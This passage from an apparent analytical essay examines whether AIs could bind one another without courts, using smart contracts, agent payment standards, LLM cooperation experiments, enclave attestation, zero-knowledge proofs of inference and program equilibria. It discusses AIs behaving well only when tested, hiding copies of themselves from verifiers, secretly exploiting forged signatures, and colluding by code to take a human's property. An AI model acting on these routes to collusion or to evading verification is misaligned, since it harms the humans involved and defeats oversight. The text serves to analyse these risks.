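The table applies the five tasks of a property system to assets that exist on a ledger and to physical assets.

| Task | Ledger assets | Chips, land and power stations |
|---|---|---|
| **Record who owns what** | The ledger shows which key or program controls each asset | The ledger can list titles, but others have to honour them |
| **Detect a taking** | Every transfer is visible, but a thief with the right key looks like the owner | An oracle has to report it |
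| **Deter it or undo it** | The rules block most takings; undoing one requires the agreement of those who run the ledger | Bonds deter small thefts by those who posted them |
| **Bind newcomers** | The rules bind everyone who uses the ledger | A newcomer without a bond has nothing to forfeit |
| **Survive a change in who is strong** | Yes, unless someone gets the keys, finds a fault or takes control of the ledger | No, once a party can gain more by force than it expects to lose |

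For assets recorded on a ledger, smart contracts do much of what a general law of property does. Their rules protect anyone who holds a key, including humans, and bind parties that are strangers to each other. This supports the first premise of the bypass argument, that AIs can make binding agreements by technical means, at least for deals that the ledger can check.

Its second premise, that these means are enough to secure what each AI holds, is much weaker. Smart contracts don't protect most of an AI's physical property. They also do little to solve Fearon's commitment problem. An AI that expects to be stronger next year could lock up a bond now as a promise not to attack. But if attacking would gain it most of a rival's wealth, the bond would have to be enormous, and the AI might recover it anyway by seizing the computers that run the ledger.

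### What AI agents use now

AI agents already make payments on ledgers, but they rarely use ledgers to bind one another to agreements. The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025, builds payment into ordinary web requests. When an agent requests data, the website replies with a price. The agent then pays in a stablecoin (a token designed to be worth one dollar) and repeats the request.

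*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counts the payments that passed through one x402 contract on Base, a ledger built on top of Ethereum. By 1 September 2026 there had been 432,913, worth $130,171 in total, with a median of about a tenth of a cent. Payments peaked at 240,098 in March and fell to 1,098 in August. About $104,000 of the total moved on one day in December 2025, and at least 42% of that was the same money passing from one address to the next. The count leaves out other ledgers and payments by other routes, so actual use is higher.

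In x402, the buyer pays before receiving anything, and the website has no bond to forfeit if it then sends nothing. This hardly matters when the price is a tenth of a cent and the buyer can go elsewhere next time, but it would matter a great deal if the buyer were paying for a month of electricity.

ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard that went into use in January 2026, is meant to help agents decide whom to trust. It provides public registers of agents' identities, feedback about them and checks on their work. Shen and colleagues found 530,266 registrations on 16 ledgers. The 505,567 pieces of feedback they found came from only 21,872 addresses, and on one ledger a single address had written all the feedback. Anyone can register or leave feedback at little cost, so an agent can easily create fake customers and fake praise. Shen and colleagues suggest requiring a bond for registration to make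 false identities more expensive.

ERC-8183, a draft standard from 2026, comes closer to the deal between A and B. A client locks up payment for a job, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator approves or rejects it. The program then pays the provider or refunds the client. The evaluator is an oracle that fully controls the outcome, so the arrangement is only as reliable as the evaluator the parties choose.

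Current use of these systems is no evidence that AIs could manage without courts, because the systems still depend heavily on ordinary law. The x402 payments on Base used USDC, a stablecoin that is worth a dollar because its issuer, Circle, holds reserves in the ordinary financial system and promises to redeem it. Circle can also freeze tokens at the request of the authorities. Agents mostly pay with plain private keys or from their operators' wallets. Of the 560 code repositories that Shen and colleagues collected, only 2 mentioned the standards that would give an agent an account with limited, revocable powers. If an agent cheats, the victim would normally have to pursue the person or company behind it, and Shen and colleagues report that nobody has yet worked out who is liable for what agents do.

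### Experiments with binding contracts

Two experiments have tested whether AI agents would use binding contracts if they had them. In both, the researchers' software enforced every deal, so the results are evidence of how willingly and skillfully the agents used contracts, but not of whether AIs could build the enforcement themselves.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six models play the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, telling each to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers tried every combination of players three times and recorded more than 50,000 decisions. They compared plain one-off games with four ways of encouraging cooperation:

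- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and remember recent rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners and see each new partner's record.
- **Mediation:** players can hand their move to a mediator whose plan everyone knows, for instance to cooperate only if all of them have done so.
- **Contracts:** players agree in advance on payments that depend on how each of them acts.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they don't. A player who exploits a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If a contract makes the exploiter pay the victim 2, exploitation yields 1, while cooperation yields 2 whatever the other player does. Each model proposed a contract or mediator, and the players voted on which proposal to use. A contract took effect only if every player then accepted it.

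The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is what the players get if nobody cooperates and 1 is what they get if everyone does. The last column comes from a simulated population in which users switch to whichever models score best.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After switching to better models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
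| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation worked best in the mixed population, but repeated interaction worked almost as well once weaker models had dropped out. Capable AIs that keep meeting the same partners may therefore gain little from binding contracts. Reputation worked badly, even though in theory it can also support full cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. This is discouraging for the shared-law argument, which depends on AIs judging each other by how they treat third parties, although much more capable AIs might do this better.

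Contracts also divided the gains unequally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied deals in which one side has to help first and hope for help in return, in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two copies of the same model cross a board of 16 squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. A player that reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left; otherwise it scores nothing. On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can finish alone. On another 20, each needs the other's help, and on the remaining 40, only the red player can finish alone.

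Six models played each board with and without contracts. Without contracts, a player could promise to pay for some of the other's steps and later break the promise. On average, the models did not keep 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

With coded contracts, the players negotiated which squares each would pay for, and another AI model turned their agreement into structured data that both had to approve. The game then moved the chips automatically, and a player that couldn't pay scored zero. With natural-language contracts, the other model reread the whole negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move.

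Coded contracts raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 79% of games with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with natural-language contracts. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few, so the players still needed to trade. Players with natural-language contracts made fewer further offers and often refused to trade because they thought their contract already covered what they needed. This looks more like a planning error than a general weakness of natural-language contracts.

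On boards where only the red player could finish alone, coded contracts raised the weaker blue player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to red's. A stronger party that gains nothing from a contract has little reason to sign one. Wyse and colleagues suggest that red may have missed better deals because finding them required working out a contract and a new route together. When the contracts instead transferred points at the end of the game, red did better when it used its strength to make take-it-or-leave-it demands, negotiating an average net gain of 7.4 points.

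## Verifiable commitments: proving what code or model is running

A bond can't deter a thief that expects to gain more than it has locked up. AIs might need fewer penalties if they could show each other what software controls their machines. If B could confirm that everything A controls runs a program that never raids, B would have little to fear from A. Cryptographic commitments, remote attestation and zero-knowledge proofs provide part of this assurance.

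### What each tool proves

A cryptographic commitment fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. To commit to a file, A runs it through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a digest, and publishes the digest. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest under a good hash function, so if A later hands over a file, B can check that it is the one A committed to. For a large model, A can hash the weights in blocks, hash the digests in pairs, and repeat until one digest remains. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, A can reveal one block out of a billion and prove that it belongs to the model by supplying only 30 other digests. A commitment shows that A had chosen a file by a certain date, but gives no evidence of what the file does or whether A runs it.

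Remote attestation ties a digest to a running machine. It relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is hardware that runs code in isolation, even from the machine's owner. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the steps:

1. The hardware loads a program and records its digest, called the measurement.
2. The program turns an input into an output and hashes the two together.
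3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and this second digest.
4. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the program it expected, and compares the second digest with the input and output it saw.

The verifier should also send a fresh random number for the report to include, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. Otherwise, the host could pass off an old report as new. To cover a model as well as a program, the enclave can hash the model's weights once at startup and include that hash in every later report, as in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026).

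Attestation adds a modest delay. When Jin and colleagues ran an AI agent with a safety filter in an Amazon enclave, responses took 34% longer on average. Producing an attestation report took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The agent called its language model over the internet, so the reports covered the program around the model but not the model itself.

The verifier also has to trust whoever made the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that a manufacturer might keep a copy of the signing key, and that attackers may find flaws in the hardware. If A made its own chips, its reports would be no more reliable than its unverified claims.

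A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it, and it doesn't need special hardware. One AI can publish an input, an output and a commitment to its weights, along with a proof that those weights turn the input into the output. Another AI can check the proof without seeing the weights.

B can catch errors with random checks that take much less computation than repeating A's work. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose A claims that the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), times the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry should be 50. B picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and multiplies both sides by the column (2, 3). The two original matrices give 104 and 236, but A's answer gives 104 and 239, so it is wrong. B would miss this error only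 if its second random number were zero, which is very unlikely if it draws from billions of numbers. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a trillion steps and this check takes 300 million. Current proof systems use related but more complex checks, which let B work from commitments alone.

### What a proof costs

The table gives recent figures for proving a model's output. The figures for zkLLM, an older system, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The others come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, which also describes Anthropic's FlashProve. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

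| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second, in large batches | 18.8 MB | Yes |

Sable and FlashProve each ran on a single graphics chip. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. An AI that proved one hundredth of its work would need roughly 40 to 50 percent more computing power, so it could practically prove a few important decisions but not all of its work. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, whereas a FlashProve proof by default checks only the next token after a passage of 1,024 tokens.

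The proofs apply to a slightly altered model. Ordinary inference rounds numbers differently on different chips, and one changed token can change everything after it, so Solberg had to define an exact whole-number version of each model. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. To prove what it was doing, an AI would have to run as the whole-number version.

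Repeated proofs can also reveal secrets. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a model's private weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without this limit, which would suit AIs that expected to deal with each other for years.

Methods that need less computation prove less. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI*, the prover commits to every intermediate value in its computation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds. The verifier then picks a random path back through the network and checks only the values along it. According to Allen and colleagues, this gives good protection against a provider that secretly runs a different model, but researchers have not yet shown that it works against a provider that makes up the intermediate values.

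Proofs about how a model was trained would also be useful, since B might want to know whether A was ever trained to deceive, but they are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time of 130.6 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, but only for a 512-token challenge, and models train on trillions of tokens.

### Showing an idea without losing it

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, apply enclaves to an old problem with selling ideas. Investors won't pay for an invention without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they can use it without paying. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 20 to the inventor alone. The inventor risks getting nothing by showing it, so they keep it secret and make 20, and the 80 that the investor's help would have added is lost.

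In an NDAI agreement, named after the non-disclosure agreement or NDA, each side sends an AI agent into an enclave:

1. The inventor gives one agent the idea, and the investor gives the other a budget.
2. The agents talk freely, and the investor's agent examines the idea and offers a price.
3. If both agents accept, the program sends the idea to the investor and the money to the inventor.
4. If either refuses, the program deletes the idea and the whole conversation.

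The inventor can now show everything. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain equally, so each side gets what it could have made alone plus half of the 80. The investor pays 60 and keeps 40. In general, if the idea is worth *ω* with the investor, and the inventor alone could make a share *α* of that, the price is (1 + *α*)*ω*/2.

The agents needn't be very good at bargaining. Suppose inventions are worth anything from 0 to 100, and the investor's agent aims to pay 60% of an invention's value but makes random errors. The inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. Without a spending limit, the investor profits on average as long as the errors stay below 40. With a limit of 60, the investor still profits on average with errors of up to 60.

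The inventor could instead offer zero-knowledge proofs of what the invention does, but these cover only the properties the buyer thought to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, sees proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, and receives an elephant. AIs that asked each other for proofs of good conduct would run the same risk.

An enclave is only as safe as the company that runs it, so Stephenson and colleagues split the secret among several. Suppose any *k* companies can recover it together. If they try, somebody catches them with probability *p*, and each then loses *C*. If nobody does, they share *ω*. Stealing doesn't pay as long as

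(1 − *p*)*ω*/*k* ≤ *pC*.

Stephenson and colleagues put the chance of detection at 4.4% when three of five companies must collude, so the secret is safe if it is worth less than about 0.138*C*, where *C* is one company's share of the future profits from selling enclaves. They estimate *C* at $7.5 billion, which gives a limit of about $1 billion, but they call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc".

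The estimate depends on customers leaving a company that steals, and *C* in the model also includes legal penalties. NDAI agreements replace a lawsuit between inventor and investor, but they still rely on reputation and law to deter the companies that run the hardware from stealing. If AIs ran the enclaves for one another, some other penalty would have to deter them. The agreement also stops protecting the idea once the deal is done, because the investor then has a copy and can pass it on.

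Enclaves might help with private information, the other cause of war in Fearon's account. Two AIs could tell a sealed program how strong they are, and it could announce a settlement without revealing the figures. But the program couldn't verify the figures, because an agent in an enclave can examine an invention but can't count the machines in a distant data centre. Each side would gain by exaggerating its strength.

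### Whether agents know they are in an enclave

An AI agent in an enclave knows about its surroundings only from what it reads. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how ten language models respond to evidence that they are in an enclave. Each model played an inventor's agent and answered an investor's questions about ten inventions, five times in each of four situations. Another model scored how much each answer gave away, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

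| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It was in an enclave, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| It was in an enclave, and an attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It was in an enclave, but the check failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less when a check failed. When it passed, seven disclosed more and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by about 71%. An unsupported claim raised average disclosure much more than the passed check that followed it, so the models believed the claim too readily, and the evidence added little.

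No model was really in an enclave, and the check just returned "true" or "false", so the experiment measured how models react to evidence, not whether they can verify it. A host that controls everything an agent reads could also fake a passed check. Whoever sends the agent can avoid this by checking the attestation from outside before handing over the secret. The agent still has to act on the result, and Bottazzi and Park had already seen a failure of this kind. In Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, models that could negotiate under NDAI terms formed fewer and weaker alliances than models that could not.

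### Contracts that check every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) constrains what an agent does instead of trying to establish what it is. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which both parties verify by remote attestation. The agent can affect whatever the contract protects only through the Airlock's tools, and must supply a mathematical proof with each use that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof contains any mistake.

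In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency's agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels that score at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The booking fails because nobody has rated the hotel, so the agent can't prove that it scores at least 7. When the agent requests a rating, the hotel gets a 5. A fraudulent email then tells the agent to send the passport to another address, but that fails too. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family.

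A valid proof must cover every situation consistent with what the agent can see, and every possible result of the action. For example, after committing €900, the agent can prove that a booking capped at €1,100 stays within the budget, but not one capped at €1,200. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, but checking it is easy. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the terms hold throughout for any agent, even a malicious one, if their assumptions about the Airlock and its tools are true.

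Those assumptions are substantial. The Airlock relies on a description of what each tool can do, and a false description could allow a harmful action. The contract also relies on an oracle to rate the hotels, an AI model that the parties choose in advance and whose verdict they agree to treat as true.

Suppose B puts the controls of A's power line in an Airlock, under a contract that keeps A's supply above a fixed level for a month. B's agent could then reroute electricity as it liked, as long as it proved that A would still get enough. That would be a much stronger promise than a bond, because B's agent couldn't choose to break it and pay the penalty. But B could still send a robot to cut the cable.

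### From attested code to safe property

Even a perfect attestation proves only that certain code ran, not that an agent won't take someone's property. To judge that, the verifier has to know what the code does, and if A keeps its program secret, B can't learn this from the measurement. Publishing the program may not be enough either. The safety filter that Jin and colleagues attested was public, but in their test it caught only 54% of unsafe content. They warn developers not to advertise proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

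Allen and colleagues describe a way to check secret code. An AI auditor in an enclave reads the program and publishes a score together with the program's digest. Later attestations show that the program now running has the same digest. A zero-knowledge proof that some code is safe would not be enough alone, because it doesn't show that the other agent is running that code. It is still unclear how often a program written to fool the auditor would succeed.

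An agent can also gain new powers while its code stays the same. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, gives the example of an agent certified to write and test code that later adds a web browser from a plug-in store. The program's digest is unchanged, so a check of the program alone would still pass. Zhou proposes a certificate that also contains a digest of every tool the agent may use and becomes invalid when the list changes.

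The host can mislead others without altering any output. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues built a system that proves which agent produced an output (*VET Your Agent*, 2025), but they note that the host can still delay outputs, suppress them or show only the ones it likes. For example, A could ask its attested agent the same question a thousand times and send B only the answer that suited it.

A more serious problem is that A might run copies of itself on machines B doesn't know about. A could run its main data centre under a program that never raids and send B a true report every hour, while another copy planned a raid from elsewhere. Each report covers only particular machines, and B also needs to know that A has no others. B might partly check this by counting the chips that leave every factory, as arms inspectors count missiles, but it would have to find all the factories and get access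 to them.

The same gap limits how far attestation can solve the commitment problem. An AI that expects to be stronger next year could put its current machines under the control of a program that will never attack, and a slower-growing AI could verify this. But most of the growth that the slower-growing AI fears will come from machines that don't exist yet. The commitment would have to cover whatever builds those machines and everything they build in turn.

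### Reading another AI's mind

AIs that could read each other's intentions would need to know less about each other's machines. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to inspect each other's minds or redesign themselves to be readable. In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, they accept that this could be a lot of trouble, but think the benefits of reliable trust could be large enough to justify it.

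Sharing weights would give AIs some advantage over people, though Assadi isn't sure it would, since people's brains can also be scanned. He objects that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and thinks they resemble brains more than formally verified software. But in the AXRP interview, Filan observes that developers can record an AI's training data and look at all of its neurons far more easily than a brain's, and Assadi agrees that researchers already understand AIs better than neuroscientists understand people. An AI with another's weights could also run the copy in as many invented situations as it liked, which nobody can do with a person.

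Zhou considers a verifier that reruns a random sample of an agent's work to check that the agent used the model it declared. If the agent passes *n* checks, the verifier can be 95% confident that it deviates in at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) of cases, which is about 0.3% after a thousand checks. The same arithmetic applies to tests of honesty, so passing them is much better evidence against frequent small thefts than against a single large one. An AI might also recognise the tests and behave well only during them.

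Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, could in principle reveal a plan that testing missed. As of 2026, researchers can link some patterns inside a model to particular concepts and trace parts of its reasoning, but they can't certify that it has no hidden goal. Much monitoring still relies on reading models' written reasoning, which works only as long as models do their important reasoning in writing and don't word it to mislead.

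Assadi is therefore right about present systems, but the redesign that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest wouldn't require anyone to understand a present system. An AI could leave its main network opaque and give control of its machines to a small program that others could verify, much as the Airlock does. This design would need a way to stop the network from acting through anything else. It might also make the AI slower than rivals without it, and then AIs would adopt it only if the trust it earned was worth more than the lost speed. Trusting a jointly designed AI raises the separate problem of hidden flaws. Simple programs that read each other's code avoid much of the difficulty of reading minds.

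### Cryptography among AIs that might break it

All three tools assume that nobody can break the cryptography. Grigor and colleagues explicitly allow the host to be fully malicious but assume it cannot forge signatures. That assumption is reasonable for a dishonest cloud company but less safe for AIs that are much better at mathematics than the people who designed the codes, because nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them because many clever people have failed to solve them.

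Some of the most important of these problems concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot seems to be very hard, even for a quantum computer. Two US standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signing messages, rely on lattice problems being hard.

Suppose an AI found a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm for these problems. Its running time would grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but far more slowly than exponential time. As an illustration, at size 1,024 a method that doubles its work with each unit of size takes 2^1024 steps, while a typical quasi-polynomial formula gives 2^100.

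No computer today could come close to running even 2^100 steps, so such a discovery would not necessarily break the standards immediately. But it would give their users reason to expect better attacks and to switch to other codes before one arrived.

Sable and FlashProve build their commitments from hash functions, so a better lattice attack would leave those commitments intact. But if enclaves signed their attestation reports with ML-DSA, which is based on lattices, such an attack could let someone forge a report from any machine. AIs could guard against this by also requiring a second signature, such as SLH-DSA, that is based on an unrelated problem, so that a forger would have to break both. SLH-DSA is a US standard built from hash functions.

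If an AI planning a theft found a practical way to forge signatures, it would have good reason to keep the method secret. Its partners would keep accepting the signatures, and might not learn that they could be forged until the AI had used the attack. AIs of similar ability could reduce this risk by searching for attacks themselves, since what one can find the others probably can too. A weaker AI couldn't rely on this against a stronger one. Longer agreements would also be riskier, because they would leave more time for someone to discover an attack.

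## Program equilibrium: agreements between programs that read each other

If AIs can show each other the code that controls their machines, each AI's code can also respond to the others' code. Suppose A and B each hand control of their robots to a program that reads the other's program before it acts. Each AI then chooses a program instead of choosing directly whether to raid. A program equilibrium is a set of such programs in which no player gains by replacing only its own. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

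### Programs that cooperate only with copies

The simplest such program compares the other program's code with its own. If the two are identical, it respects the other's machines. Otherwise, it raids them. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described this program in the 1980s, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot.

In the prisoner's dilemma between the two data centres, A and B get 3 each if both submit CliqueBot. If A submits anything else, B's CliqueBot raids, which leaves A with 1 if it raids too and 0 if it doesn't. A therefore loses at least 2 by switching, even if the two will never meet again and nobody else is watching. Reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always raid are also in equilibrium. Neither AI can get more than 1 against a program that always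 raids.

CliqueBot is very fragile. If B adds a comment to its copy, the two programs raid each other, even though a comment has no effect on what a program does. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the same happens if A writes the program in Python and B writes it in C++. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A and B could give their programs a list of acceptable partners, but somebody would have to examine each one beforehand.

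### Programs that look for a proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does, however that program is written. Barasz and colleagues study one called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will respect its machines. It respects the other's machines if it finds a proof and raids them otherwise. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its rules of proof never prove anything false, because it holds back only when the other program will too.

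When FairBot meets FairBot, the two programs cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. This outcome is much less obvious. Each program's search for a proof seems to depend on the other's, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take any statement S, and suppose a system of proof can establish that *if* a proof of S exists, S is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove S itself. For the two FairBots, the argument runs as follows:

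1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots respect each other's machines.
2. If a proof of S exists, each FairBot will find it, learn that the other will hold back, and hold back too. S will then be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so the system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The FairBots don't need to share a programming language, or even the same rules of proof, provided their rules have enough in common.

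The outcome depends heavily on what a program has to prove. A more trusting program respects the other's machines unless it finds a proof that the other will raid. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that two of these trusting programs raid each other. Löb's theorem applies to them as well, but here it makes it provable that both will raid.

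When a trusting program meets FairBot, FairBot raids and the trusting program doesn't. This was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues proved it with a symmetry argument. Swapping "respect" and "raid" throughout FairBot's code produces the trusting program, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never respects a program that raids it, so FairBot must be the one that raids.

FairBot as described might search forever. Critch therefore studied a version that gives up after checking every proof of up to *k* characters, and proved that two of these also cooperate if *k* is large enough. How large *k* must be is still unknown, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem. Until it is solved, nobody can tell whether two real machines could finish the search in time to use the result.

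### A program that robs the harmless

FairBot respects any program that provably respects it, including one that never raids anyone. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw, because FairBot gets 3 against such a program when it could get 5 by raiding it. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which respects another program only if it can prove that the other will respect PrudentBot and would raid a program that always raids. PrudentBot respects FairBot and copies of itself, and raids programs that never retaliate.

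A human owner who could not retaliate would fail PrudentBot's test in the same way. The technique therefore allows AIs to be perfectly reliable partners to each other while exploiting anyone harmless, much as Yudkowsky and Soares's farmer does.

PrudentBot is harder to run when the length of proofs is limited. To confirm that FairBot would raid an unconditional raider, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's proof search would fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that proving a search has failed can take more characters than the search allowed, and how many more is an open question.

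### Programs that run each other

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed that a program run the other program and copy its choice, which is simpler than proving what the other will do. If both programs did only this, they would run each other forever, so Oesterheld's program has a small chance of holding back without running the other program.

Suppose this chance is 5%. When two such programs meet, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on for 20 steps on average, until one holds back without running the other. Every program in the chain then copies that choice, so A and B get 3 each. If A instead submits a program that always raids, B's program holds back 5% of the time and otherwise runs A's program and copies its raid. A then gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, far less than 3.

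The main attraction of simulation is that a program can run another without understanding it. But the method fails if A's program can tell a simulation from the real encounter, because A's program could then behave well in the simulation and still raid B afterwards.

Simulations are also less likely to finish in groups of three or more. In a group of three, if each run has a 5% chance of stopping and otherwise runs both of the other programs, the whole process finishes only about 5% of the time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs one shared list of random numbers, which fixes in advance how many levels of simulation there will be. Each program passes a shortened list to those it runs, so every branch ends.

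Sharing a list of random numbers also helps programs punish together. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and can split them evenly, for 10 each. A pirate who runs off with the loot gets 14, and up to two of them can do this. Two pirates can together hire a lawyer, who enforces a split of 9 each, but a pirate who hires the lawyer alone can't deter a thief. With shared random numbers, the two honest pirates detect a cheat together and both hire the lawyer. Without shared numbers, each runs separate simulations, and one may miss a pirate who cheats only some of the time. Cooper and colleagues prove that in this case, programs that work only by running one another can't sustain the even split.

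### Which programs work together

AIs with different designers might well choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that in the prisoner's dilemma, FairBot, PrudentBot, the simulating program and another proof-based program all cooperate with each other under two conditions. First, the simulating program must only rarely hold back without simulating its partner, or its partner would gain by raiding it. Second, PrudentBot must accept that the simulating program will occasionally hold back against a program that always raids. If PrudentBot required proof that its partner always raids such a program, it would raid the simulating program. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four.

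| Program | Rule | Meets a rewritten version of itself | Meets a program that never raids |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | Respect only an identical program | Raids | Raids |
| **FairBot** | Respect a program that provably respects it | Respects | Respects |
| **PrudentBot** | As FairBot, but only if the other would raid an unconditional raider | Respects | Raids |
| **Simulating program** | Occasionally respect without looking; otherwise run the other program and copy it | Respects | Respects |

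This compatibility is easier to achieve in the prisoner's dilemma than in most dealings, because the game has only one obvious way to cooperate. When several deals would leave both sides better off, two programs can both be written to cooperate, but on incompatible terms.

### What programs can sustain

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program equilibria, which is a general result about the outcomes they can sustain. For each player, there is a lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player down, however well the player responds. Programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player more than this amount. The proof uses programs like CliqueBot, which carry out the agreed plan if everybody has submitted the agreed program and otherwise punish whoever has not.

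In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can hold the other to at most 1 by raiding. Programs can therefore sustain 3 each, but they can also sustain much less equal outcomes. Suppose A's program raids half the time and B's never does, as long as each finds the agreed code in the other. A then gets 4 on average and B gets 1.5. B has no reason to replace its program, because A's program would then always raid, leaving B with at most 1. The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes the players will reach, or whether it will be fair.

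Cooper and colleagues show that programs that simulate each other can sustain the same wide range of outcomes if they share random numbers. This holds for any number of players, and the programs are much less fragile than CliqueBot because they respond only to what other programs do.

### Two AIs and a human

In an invented example similar to the pirates' game, two AIs and a human hold 10 units of property each. The human has no program in the game and can't stop the AIs. If the AIs fight each other, each ends up with at most 5 units. If they jointly take the human's share, they waste 2 units and end up with 14 each.

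Both AIs could submit a *taking program*, which robs the human if the other AI's program does too, and otherwise attacks the other AI. They could instead both submit a *protecting program*, which attacks the other AI if that AI's program is going to take from the human's share, and otherwise leaves everyone alone.

| | B submits the protecting program | B submits the taking program |
|---|---|---|
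| **A submits the protecting program** | AIs get 10 each; the human keeps 10 | The AIs fight and get at most 5 each |
| **A submits the taking program** | The AIs fight and get at most 5 each | AIs get 14 each; the human gets 0 |

Both matching pairs are program equilibria. An AI's payoff falls from 14 to at most 5 if it alone abandons the taking program, and from 10 to at most 5 if it alone switches from the protecting program to the taking program. The technique binds the AIs equally well whichever program they choose. This supports the third premise of the bypass argument, that technical enforcement works however the parties treat outsiders. It also means that AIs could protect humans by code if they wanted to.

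Both AIs prefer 14 to 10, so if they can discuss their programs beforehand, they will choose to rob the human unless they care about people or fear consequences beyond this single encounter. In a program equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching programs alone, but here both gain 4 by switching together.

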